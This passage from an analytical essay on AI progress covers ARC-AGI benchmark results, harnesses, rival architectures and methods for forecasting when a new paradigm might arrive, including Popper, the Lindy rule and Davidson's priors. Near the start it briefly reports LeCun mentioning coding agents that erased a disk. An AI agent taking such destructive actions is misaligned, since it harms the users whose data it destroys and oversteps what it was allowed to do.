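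LeCun now puts more weight on guarantees. In the 2026 interview he said that language models cannot become reliable and safe, because they contain nothing that checks an output against the facts and nobody can be sure what an agent built on one will do. He mentioned coding agents that had erased a disk. His own design would simulate the consequences of each plan and discard any plan that breaks a safety rule. He concedes that designers might get the rules wrong and that the simulation might be inaccurate. Inaccuracy is a serious problem because errors in a simulation also multiply the further ahead it runs. His design would make failures easier to trace, but he has yet to show that it would make them rarer on long tasks.

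A 50% success rate is still far below what most employers would accept without supervision. Reliability therefore remains a weakness of present systems, though it appears to have been improving since 2019, and nobody has shown where that improvement would stop.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet built ARC-AGI, which first appeared in 2019, to resist scaling, so its history is a useful check on these claims. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. No two puzzles share a rule, so memorising old ones should not help. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. In 2020, the winner of a public competition with 913 teams scored about 20 percent by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations.

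Over the next four years, developers made language models vastly larger, but they still did badly. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that even the latest models in March 2026 performed poorly on the first version of the test when they did not reason before answering. Two other methods brought breakthroughs in 2024. One was test-time training, which briefly retrains a network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers, and it reached 53.5 percent. The other was the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 and o3. That year, Chollet still called language models an off-ramp on the road to AGI. His foundation now credits reasoning models with real but limited fluid intelligence, the ability to handle problems unlike any seen before.

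The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but required longer chains of reasoning. People take about five minutes per puzzle. The best team in that year's competition scored 24 percent with a small model. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent.

Part of that rise may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of them, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. The foundation suspects that this happened, deliberately or not. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to colours by the number codes that ARC-AGI uses, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the name of the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on that year's competition, describes this as a new form of contamination that results from the models' dependence on knowledge.

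For the third version, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. Players receive no instructions and no stated goal. At least two people out of ten had to finish each game on their first try before the foundation would include it, so "humans solve 100 percent" means that every game has been solved by somebody, not that each person can solve them all. For every level a model completes, its score is

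(human moves / model's moves)²

A model that needs ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level scores 1 percent on it. The foundation stops a run after five times as many moves as a person needs, so a model that finished every level just inside the limit would still score about 4 percent. The first results were well below that, so the models were failing to finish most levels.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Score on the standard test |
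|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| Astra | September | 62.7% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from the foundation's April revision. When the test launched, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the same model 0.25 percent. The foundation was then comparing models with the second-best human player, but it now uses a player nearer the middle of the range. The scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol appear in a July essay in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* by Alberto, who expected models to saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend held.

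### Where the gains came from

More pretraining cannot explain the results on the first two versions, because larger models without reasoning failed. Reasoning training can, but it does not by itself explain the results on the third version, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both reason at length and scored under half a percent. The companies have said little about what changed between the spring and autumn of 2026. Without figures for the compute that went into Opus 5 and Astra, outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from larger training runs and how much from better ones.

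Astra's results depended heavily on its harness, the program that passes a game's images to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses it when it grows too long. With the second harness, Astra's best score rose from 62.7 to 99.9 percent, and the cost of the run fell from about $26,000 to $19,000.

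In the standard harness, longer thinking raised Astra's score from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum effort. In the second harness it made almost no difference, with scores of 98.4 percent at medium effort and 98.6 percent at maximum. Astra probably spent much of its extra thinking in the standard harness reconstructing what it had worked out earlier and lost.

Critics could object that the second harness gives the model outside help. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet addressed such help in July, after OpenAI published its results for GPT-5.6 Sol. He ruled out software made for the benchmark but accepted general settings open to every customer, if the company reports them and the cost. That seems right, because memory is useful in any game, while hand-made strategies do not carry over to new ones. In an early trial,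 a harness with hand-made strategies raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on one game and left it at 0 on another.

Software still cannot be the main explanation, because the standard score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent between two OpenAI models released about two months apart. It is unclear how much of that rise came from training aimed at this kind of game. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and OpenAI presumably developed Astra after that too. Guanghan Ning, who runs a private benchmark of puzzle games called Witness, found that Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less there than on ARC-AGI-3, and only tied with two other models. On one game that combined rules in an unusual way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answered that one bad game may be an accident and that Opus 5 improved across Witness as a whole, which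 Ning accepted. One would expect a real but smaller gain on unfamiliar tests if Opus 5 had both better general reasoning and training aimed at this kind of game.

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when the third version came out, Chollet said any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Scores then rose from under 1 percent to nearly 100 in six months. His foundation had written in April that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "still well outside our reach". The games do not test for that kind of innovation, so Astra's scores do not show whether such machines are still out of reach.

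Solving the games is still a limited achievement. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* cites ARC Prize's own caution that the games are closed environments and that a perfect score does not prove AGI. Nothing in a game changes until the player moves, and each game has a definite end and takes a person about 20 minutes at most. The score is based on the number of moves, not the amount of thinking. Astra used fewer moves than the median player on 96 percent of levels, but the run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $340 per game. The games do not test learning that has to last for months, the handling of noisy sensory data or the pursuit of goals that nobody can check.

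### Adding parts or replacing the method

Genewein and colleagues list several things that current methods lack, including a nearly unlimited context, working memory, continual learning, and training that makes agents decide well in interactive settings. They expect AGI to need at least some of these, but call them evolutions of the present method. They reserve "paradigm shift" for something like an entirely new architecture or training procedure.

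The ARC-AGI-3 results fit this view well. Keeping a model's reasoning between moves is a modest addition, and it closed most of a gap that looked fundamental in the spring. Reasoning training was an addition too. The foundation points out that step-by-step reasoning started as a prompting trick and that developers later built it into the models. It expects the best harness ideas to be built in too.

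However, Genewein and colleagues count a topic as an evolution if a large community is already working on it with frontier models, so their classification depends on who is doing the research as well as on how different the idea is. World models appear both among the possible evolutions, as something developers might integrate or that might emerge from training, and among the possible paradigm shifts, as explicit representations. If almost any success can count as an evolution after the fact, the view is hard to refute. It is most useful as a prediction about cost and speed, because a company can add a component to a working system within a product cycle, while a new method first has to catch up with years of tuning.

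Even the system LeCun described in his 2026 interview includes a language model, which would handle talking, coding and mathematics. A world model would predict consequences, and a third layer would hold the goals and safety rules. He and DeepMind's researchers disagree mainly about which part should control the system. He also predicted that by early 2027 the need for a paradigm shift will be obvious to everyone, though a solution may not exist by then.

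### How the rival designs have done

World models can control robots on a small scale. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding model with about 1.2 billion parameters. It was trained on more than a million hours of video and then on only 62 hours of robot recordings, the kind of efficiency LeCun promises. It could then guide robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. LeWorldModel, published in March 2026, has just 15 million parameters and learns directly from pixels. It succeeded 96 percent of the time on Push-T, a simple task of pushing a block into position, and planned up to nearly 50 times faster than existing methods. It also trained stably, which had been difficult with earlier designs of this type. Nobody has shown that these results hold at anything like the size of Llama 3.1 405B, which is 27,000 times larger than LeWorldModel.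 AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion to test whether they do, but has given no date for its first model.

V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers. LeCun mainly disputes the training objective, so his approach could succeed without replacing the transformer.

Designs for continual learning are at a similar stage. In late 2025, Behrouz and colleagues at Google presented Hope, a network whose parts update at different speeds, so that some keep changing while the model reads. In their tests, with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, Hope predicted text a little better than a standard transformer, but many other architectures have also looked slightly better at that size.

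Very small networks have done surprisingly well on the older ARC-AGI puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More*, which won ARC Prize's top paper award for 2025, describes a network with 7 million parameters that repeatedly revises its answer. Without pretraining on text, it solved about 45 percent of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and 8 percent in the second, more than several large reasoning models of the time. But the network can only solve the type of puzzle it was built for, and large language models have since passed 90 percent on both versions.

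None of these designs has matched transformer language models across a wide range of tasks at large scale. This is weaker evidence against them than it sounds, because nobody has spent frontier-sized budgets on them. A design whose advantage grows with compute, as the transformer's did, would also look unimpressive in such small trials.

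## Why a discovery cannot be dated in advance

Researchers cannot tell from small trials which rival design, if any, will outperform the transformer, or when. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that such ignorance is unavoidable, because nobody can use scientific methods to predict what people will discover later.

### Popper's argument

Popper set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was arguing against historicism, the belief that history develops towards a fixed end according to laws, as in Marx's theory. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that we cannot predict how our knowledge will grow, so we cannot predict history. A blog essay, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes his claim to have refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons".

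The argument depends on the premise about knowledge. Popper defended this premise by arguing that no predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. Suppose someone in 2015 had tried to predict which design would replace the LSTM in language modelling. A prediction detailed enough to build from would have described the transformer two years before it was published, so that person would have made the discovery instead of predicting it.

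This argument rules out describing an idea before anyone has it, but not estimating the chance that some suitable idea will come. Engineers in 1900 could say what a flying machine would do without knowing how to build one, and they could have estimated the odds that somebody would build one within ten years. Insurers similarly estimate how many houses will burn down next year without knowing which ones. The argument also doesn't apply to people who already have the idea. A company that has tested an unpublished method can predict its release fairly well, even if outsiders cannot.

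Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a more serious problem for anyone estimating such odds. Astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, so Popper held that it cannot by itself support a prediction. But he accepted that trends are useful in practice, and researchers can measure how useful they are.

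### Discovery as a random arrival

The simplest model of an undated discovery assumes that its arrival rate, the chance per unit of time that someone makes it if nobody has yet, never changes. If the rate is r, the chance that the discovery has come by time t is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−rt)

and the average wait is 1/r. With an average wait of 10 years, there is a 10 percent chance of the discovery within about 1 year, a 50 percent chance within 7 and a 90 percent chance within 23. So even someone who knew the rate exactly could give only a very wide range of dates.

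In this model, the time already spent waiting does not change the expected remaining wait. If eight years pass without the discovery, the average remaining wait is still ten years, just as a player who has thrown a die for an hour without a six is no more likely to get one on the next throw. A forecaster could say "ten years away, on average" every year for decades without contradicting herself.

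That changes if she doesn't know the rate. Suppose she thinks the average wait is equally likely to be 5 years or 50. Ten years without a discovery are six times as likely if the average is 50, so after such a wait she should lower her probability that it is 5 from 50 percent to about 14. Her estimate of the chance of a discovery in the following year falls from 10 percent to about 4.

The rate may also rise as more people work on the problem. The table compares a constant rate with these two cases. In the last row, the rate starts at the same level as in the first row and then grows by 25 percent a year.

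| Assumption about the rate | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, average wait of 10 years | 1 year | 7 years | 23 years |
| Constant but unknown, average wait of 5 or 50 years | 1 year | 9 years | 80 years |
| Rising by 25 percent a year | 1 year | 4 years | 8 years |

The 10 percent date is about the same in every row, because it depends almost entirely on today's rate. The 90 percent date ranges from 8 to 80 years away. Two forecasters can therefore agree about next year and still disagree by decades about when the discovery becomes 90 percent likely.

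More effort does not guarantee a higher rate of discovery, because the remaining ideas may be harder to find. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, a large increase in effort might only keep the rate of discovery constant. The rate could also stay near zero until some necessary tool exists and then jump.

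### When several people have the same idea

The best argument that discoveries are more predictable is that people often make the same discovery independently. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 examples. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace developed the theory of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes more or less inevitable once a society has the parts and a use for it.

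Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that several people normally make the same discovery independently, and that many discoveries appear to have a single author only because rivals dropped their work when they heard someone had beaten them to it. If he was right, the loss of one gifted researcher rarely delays an idea for long, and a forecaster can learn something by checking whether an idea's preconditions are in place.

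Merton and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two independent discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price showed that chance alone could produce such a pattern. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples, on average two people will grab the same apple in 184 cases, three in 61 and four in 15, which is close to Merton and Barber's counts. Nobody will touch 368 of the apples. On this model, many ideas have several discoverers even though more than a third of the ideas within reach go unfound.

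Price chose the number of apples to suit the data, so the match does not prove his model. But it does show that multiple discoveries can be common even if their timing depends heavily on luck. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and most biologists ignored them until other botanists rediscovered them in 1900, although the preconditions had been in place for 34 years. Multiple discovery is therefore better evidence that an idea will eventually be found than of when it will be found.

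### Dates from people close to the work

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had split the atom the year before, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". He was thinking of his laboratory's method of firing protons at nuclei. Nuclei repel protons, so most of the protons miss, and the process uses far more energy than it releases.

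By his own later account, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about Rutherford's speech in *The Times* and soon thought of using neutrons, which nuclei do not repel. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would keep itself going. Szilard did not know which element would do this. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the reaction he needed, the fission of uranium, in December 1938, and the first controlled chain reaction ran in Chicago four years later. Rutherford was right about the method he knew, but he wrongly assumed that his prediction applied to every method anyone might think of.

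Wilbur Wright had even better information about his own field. In a 1908 speech, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that "man would not fly for fifty years". Their glider had just produced far less lift than they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, tested many wing shapes and found errors in the figures they had relied on. They flew in December 1903. If the chance of success were the same every year and the average wait were fifty years, there would be a 4 percent chance of flight within two years, and Wright seems to have thought it less likely than that.

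Forecasts for controlled fusion have erred in the other direction. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. Physicists already understood the reaction, and the hydrogen bomb had shown that people could set it off. But physicists lacked a way to hold extremely hot gas in place for long enough, and the gas proved unstable in ways they had not expected. No fusion power station yet supplies electricity, although in December 2022 American researchers got more energy out of a fuel pellet than their lasers had delivered to it. The lasers had drawn about a hundred times that output from the grid.

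Like extreme-ultraviolet lithography, fusion had a clear goal and an unsolved engineering problem. A 1976 American government plan gave dates for a demonstration plant ranging from about 1990 to never, depending on the budget, and later budgets were closer to the low end. If fusion had had the same chance of success every year, and the average wait had been Bhabha's two decades, the chance of waiting at least 71 years would have been only 3 percent. The long wait is therefore good evidence that he overestimated the yearly chance of success, at least for the money governments were willing to spend.

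These forecasts are famous because they were wrong, so they are not evidence of how often experts are wrong. They do show that people who know a problem well can still make large errors in either direction.

### How smooth trends can rest on unpredictable inventions

If a trend depends on many independent discoveries, good and bad luck largely cancel out. Suppose discoveries arrive at random, each adds the same amount to progress, and a forecaster expects n of them over some period. The actual number will typically differ from n by about √n, so the relative error is about 1/√n. This is 10 percent for a hundred expected discoveries and 71 percent for two. When two are expected, there is also a 14 percent chance that none arrives.

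When discoveries differ in size, a single large one can dominate the uncertainty. If the gains are x₁, x₂ and so on, the relative spread is roughly

√(x₁² + x₂² + …) / (x₁ + x₂ + …)

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, the transformer supplied 72 percent of the gain in training efficiency up to 2023 and the Chinchilla correction another 16 percent. Those shares give a relative spread of about 75 percent, as if fewer than two equal discoveries had produced the whole gain. Genewein and colleagues instead attribute algorithmic gains largely to many small changes. If they are right, the trend is much safer to extend.

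The calculation also assumes that the discoveries are independent. If one source funds a hundred lines of research, a funding cut can slow them all at once.

The best test of trend forecasts outside AI is in Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly. For each technology, they took a past date and used only the five yearly cost changes before it to forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

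In their basic model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a fixed amount μ plus a random shock. The shocks add up over time. If a forecaster estimates μ from m yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from the accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term from error in estimating μ. When μ is estimated from five yearly changes, the expression rises from 1.2 at one year to 100 at twenty. The typical error grows with the square root of the expression, so it increases about ninefold. The real errors grew at close to this rate, although Farmer and Lafond could match their size only by assuming that part of each year's shock carries over into the next. Some trends broke, but the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

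Solar modules had been getting about 10 percent cheaper each year and cost 82 cents per watt in 2013. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that they would cost more than that in 2030 at about 5 percent. Their formula gives a middle estimate for 2030 of about 15 cents, with a 95 percent range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. Even a steady trend thus leaves a wide range of possible prices after 17 years. Farmer and Lafond also found that costs were more erratic for technologies that improved faster. This is a reason for caution about AI, where estimates of yearly efficiency gains are often severalfold.

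Farmer and Lafond's choice of technologies makes trends look more reliable than they would have seemed at the time. Nuclear power and solar cells both entered practical use in the late 1950s. Solar modules have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity has become two or three times as expensive. Farmer and Lafond dropped nuclear power from their tests because its cost had not fallen, but a forecaster in 1958 could not have known to leave it out. Each record also starts after the technology was invented, so the study shows how well people can forecast improvements to an invention but doesn't test whether they can forecast when one will arrive.

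### How often a trend jumps

Researchers at AI Impacts (2015) collected cases of sudden technological progress to help judge whether AI might advance the same way. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports their results for 37 trends. The researchers projected each trend forward from its past and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump equaled. Ten events clearly caused jumps of more than a century of progress, and another 53 caused smaller or less certain jumps.

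On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a large, clear jump, or about 1 percent per decade. Yet such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked many of the trends in the hope of finding jumps.

Nuclear weapons caused the starkest jump. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. The highest known temperature for superconductivity also jumped, although physicists had taken a 1957 theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of material that superconducted at around that temperature, and a year later they found a related one that did so above 90 kelvin.

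The two AI trends in the study had no large jumps. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the earlier trend in an image-recognition contest. Computer chess improved so smoothly that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. Two trends are too few to support a general rule about AI, but AlexNet shows that a discovery can change a field's methods without moving its results far from the earlier trend.

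Some jumps were predictable once the invention behind them existed. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner six years later, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft gained speed and range, and in 1919, 16 years after the first flight, one crossed the Atlantic nonstop at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Someone who had tracked those gains could have foreseen the jump in the transatlantic speed record, although Wilbur Wright had not foreseen the invention itself two years ahead.

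Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in growth rate. Grace counts 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who adds the jump to the old trend but keeps the old growth rate will still be wrong.

Genewein and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about AI. They call predicting a true paradigm shift "near impossible" and forecasts of what follows one "quite vacuous", because a new method may need very different amounts of compute, energy and data. A forecaster can still use limits that apply to any method, such as the energy it takes to switch a transistor on a conventional chip, but those limits are too loose to predict when a discovery will happen.

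They add that researchers may recognise a new paradigm only once someone has tried it at large scale. A trial of that size takes money and a lot of engineering, often with chips and software designed for the old method. Somebody may therefore have already published the next paradigm without anyone recognising it.

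## Estimating the wait for a new idea and the delay before it matters

The simplest way to estimate the wait for a new idea is to look at how long ago the last comparable one arrived. Scott Alexander does this in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, which responds to people who argue that AGI is too far off to worry about because it needs a new paradigm. The transformer came out nine years ago, so he expects an advance of that size in about nine more years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects to wait about sixteen years, with the same chance of one within five.

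Many people who think language models are enough also expect AGI in three to five years. Alexander therefore argues that the need for a new paradigm does not justify expecting AGI only in "some vague indefinite future".

### The arithmetic behind nine years

Alexander calls his rule Lindy's law: the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. Here, that something is the time since the transformer without anything comparable. According to *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023), the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot took the name from an anecdote about comedians' careers.

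The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the numbers from one assumption, which is that we are looking at this stretch from a random point within it. Let L be its full length and T the part that has already passed. T/L is then equally likely to be any fraction between 0 and 1. The next idea comes within t years if L is at most T + t, which means that T/L is at least T/(T + t). The chance of that is

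1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

| Chance that the idea has come | As big as the transformer (T = 9) | As big as deep learning (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander gives only the first two rows. His formula gives a one-in-four chance of a new transformer by 2029, but also a one-in-four chance that none comes before 2053 and a one-in-ten chance that none comes before 2107. Ord points out that this distribution has no finite average, because the very long waits pull it up without limit. In *Against the Copernicans*, a blog post that argues against Gott's principle, Brian (2007) quotes a more general version, in which the remaining wait is between a and b times the past wait with probability 1/(a + 1) − 1/(b + 1). For a past wait of nine years, the middle 95 percent of that distribution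 runs from twelve weeks to 351 years.

The estimate also grows as time passes. If 2035 arrives without a successor to the transformer, the median wait will be 18 years instead of nine. Ord shows that the constant-rate model produces the same pattern if the rate is unknown, because each year without a discovery is evidence of a lower rate.

### Laplace's rule and Davidson's correction

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace approached a similar problem by imagining an urn with an unknown mix of black and white balls. Someone has drawn n balls, putting each one back, and all were white. If every possible mix was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). Counting each of the nine years since the transformer as a white ball gives a 1/11, or 9 percent, chance of a new idea in the next year. The chance over the next nine years is 47 percent, close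 to the Lindy estimate.

The result depends slightly on what counts as a draw. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses the example of a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. The rule gives a 67 percent chance that the next decade will also have none if a draw is a decade, but 52 percent if a draw is a year. The paper removes this dependence by treating time as continuous, and for a single past event its result is exactly Gott's formula.

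A more serious fault is that both routes overestimate the chance of a breakthrough, which is easiest to see early on. One month after the transformer came out, the Lindy formula would have given an even chance of a comparable breakthrough within another month, and a 92 percent chance within a year. Nobody who knew anything about research would have believed that. Laplace's rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success on the first draw, and it takes many failures to bring that estimate down to a low level.

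Davidson (2021) tried to correct this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He estimated when AGI would arrive, rather than a single idea. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person and at no greater cost. Laplace's rule, with one draw a year since the field's founding conference in 1956, gives a 20 percent chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But it also implies that, in 1956, the chance of AGI within ten years was 91 percent.

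Davidson replaces the initial 50 percent with a first-trial probability p, the chance that the first year of work succeeds. After n years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (1/p + n)

With p = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. With p = 1/300, the annual chance of success starts at a third of a percent and falls only to 1/364 after 64 failures. After n failures, the chance of success within the next m years is m / (1/p + n + m − 1). For p = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, that is 16/379, or about 4 percent.

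The answer depends mostly on p, which Davidson has to choose. He looked at several groups of comparable problems:

- Eleven technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build, and did, took a median of 75 years. Davidson's estimates from this group range from 1/300 to 1/50. He allows for the fact that he listed only successes.
- Inventions that transformed work and society have been so rare that p should be below about 1/130.
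- Well-known mathematical conjectures have had a chance of about 1/170 a year of being solved. These data are the best of the lot, but he considers the comparison the least relevant.

Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for p, the probability that the first trial succeeds, with 1/300 as his central choice. A commenter quoted in *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that a "first trial" is not clearly defined and so has no sensible probability. Davidson can partly answer this. If a forecaster chooses p so that success has, say, a 10 percent chance in the first twenty years, the length of a single trial hardly matters, although the forecaster still has to estimate the 10 percent.

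The same correction applies to ideas. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 gave even odds of another transformer-sized idea within nine years, which corresponds to p = 1/10. After nine years without one, Davidson's formula gives a median wait of 18 more years, twice the Lindy figure, and a 25 percent chance of such an idea within six years instead of three. A forecaster who was less hopeful in 2017 would now expect a longer wait.

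### Counting work instead of years

A year of AI research in 2026 involves far more work than a year in 1960 did, so Davidson also counted trials by researchers and by compute. When counting by researchers, he defined a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He took 4.3 percent a year, the long-run growth rate of American research, as the normal pace for a field, and used the growth in published papers to estimate that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11 percent a year. At that pace, AI gets about two and a half times as many trials per year as an ordinary field, which raises his estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4 percent to 8 percent.

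Counting each 1 percent increase in the compute of the largest training run raises the estimate to 15 percent, partly because Davidson gave half the weight to a later starting date for that version. His final estimate is 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18. It combines all three counts and assigns a 10 percent chance to AGI being impossible.

Compute has since grown much faster than in his cautious case. In that case, the largest run of 2036 would cost $100 million at a hundredth of the 2020 price per operation, which gives about 6.5×10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so almost all of the trials he had spread over sixteen years took place in five.

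The effect is larger for a single idea. Suppose the number of AI researchers has grown by 11.4 percent a year since 2017, the rate at which published papers had been growing when Davidson wrote, and keeps growing at that rate. Today's researchers would then need 5.8 years to do all the work the field has done since the transformer. If the Lindy rule applies to work, the median wait is the time the field takes to do that much work again, which is 4.5 years because the field is growing.

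A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the forum post that introduced Davidson's study, argues that if the number of people asking when AI will arrive grows exponentially, a randomly chosen asker should expect to be one doubling away from its arrival. At 11.4 percent annual growth, a doubling takes 6.4 years.

| Method, nine years after the transformer | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
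|---|---|---|---|
| Lindy rule, in calendar years | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Davidson's formula with p = 1/10, in calendar years | 6 years | 18 years | 162 years |
| Lindy rule, in researcher-years | 1.7 years | 4.5 years | 17 years |
| The same, if ideas get harder at the rate seen in chips | 2.4 years | 6.6 years | 33 years |

The 25 percent date differs by about four years between the rows, and the 90 percent date by well over a century. Growth in the number of researchers removes most of the long tail, which matches Ord's finding that the Lindy effect disappears when the underlying rate rises exponentially. Anyone who believes that the field will keep growing at this pace and that ideas are not getting harder to find should reject both the nine-year and 81-year figures.

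### Whether ideas get harder faster than researchers multiply

Alexander expects this objection. He argues that the time between advances stays roughly constant in practice because the number of researchers grows as new ideas become harder to find. He thinks the unusually fast growth of AI research, later helped by AI systems, will bring advances sooner than Lindy's law predicts, so he calls the law "a useful upper bound".

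The standard evidence is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who also supplied the 18-fold figure for Moore's law. They measured research productivity by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers working on it. It fell by nearly 7 percent a year for computer chips and by about 5 percent a year for the American economy as a whole, and it also fell for crop yields and medicine. Progress in chips stayed steady only because the industry kept adding researchers.

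This partly supports Alexander's claim that progress is usually steady. If AI ideas get harder to find at the rate seen in chips while the number of researchers grows by 11.4 percent a year, useful effort still grows by about 4 percent a year. The last row of the table assumes this.

But the difficulty of finding new ideas probably depends on how much progress a field has already made, and AI has moved faster than chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by roughly 35 percent a year in the period Bloom and colleagues studied, while Genewein and colleagues put algorithmic progress in AI at a factor of three a year. If each proportional gain made the next one as much harder in AI as it did in chips, the work needed for each new AI idea would grow by about 28 percent a year, more than twice as fast as the supply of researchers. The wait would then be longer than the Lindy estimate. This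 calculation extrapolates far from a result about chips, and much of the measured gain in AI came from larger training runs. Still, the changed assumption is plausible, and it would make Alexander's upper bound on the wait a lower bound.

His argument is also in tension with his claim that laboratories avoid new paradigms while scaling still works. If they do, most of the new researchers are refining language models, and the number looking for a replacement has grown much less than the field has.

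### What belongs on the list

Alexander's list of landmark discoveries has six entries: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (a network with at least one layer between input and output) in 1967, deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He runs the Lindy calculation on one entry at a time. Sevilla and Erdil give a formula that uses several. If a list contains S events and the first one happened T years ago, the chance of no further event in the next t years is

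(1 + t/T)^(−S)

| Events on the list | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.7 years | 2 years | 18 years |
| Deep learning, transformer, chatbots and reasoning | 1.2 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| Deep learning and the transformer | 2.5 years | 7 years | 35 years |
| All six, starting in the mid-1950s | 3.4 years | 9 years | 33 years |
| Transformer only | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |

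The median wait ranges from two to nine years, depending only on which past events a forecaster considers as important as the breakthrough still needed for AGI. The short lists of recent events also leave out the longest gap, which on Alexander's list runs from 1967 to 2010.

Someone else would have drawn up a different list. Alexander leaves out backpropagation, the procedure that almost all neural networks use to learn, which became well known in 1986, and the LSTM of 1997. Adding both shortens the median wait for the full list from about nine years to six. Also, some of his dates mark discoveries and others mark product releases. Researchers had published the basic method of training on human feedback by 2017 and described step-by-step prompting in 2022, two years before OpenAI's o1.

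Any such list is also least reliable for recent years. A list made in 2005 might well have left out the LSTM, which few companies used at the time, and the nine years since the transformer may have produced important ideas that aren't yet recognized.

### Whether the Lindy rule suits inventions

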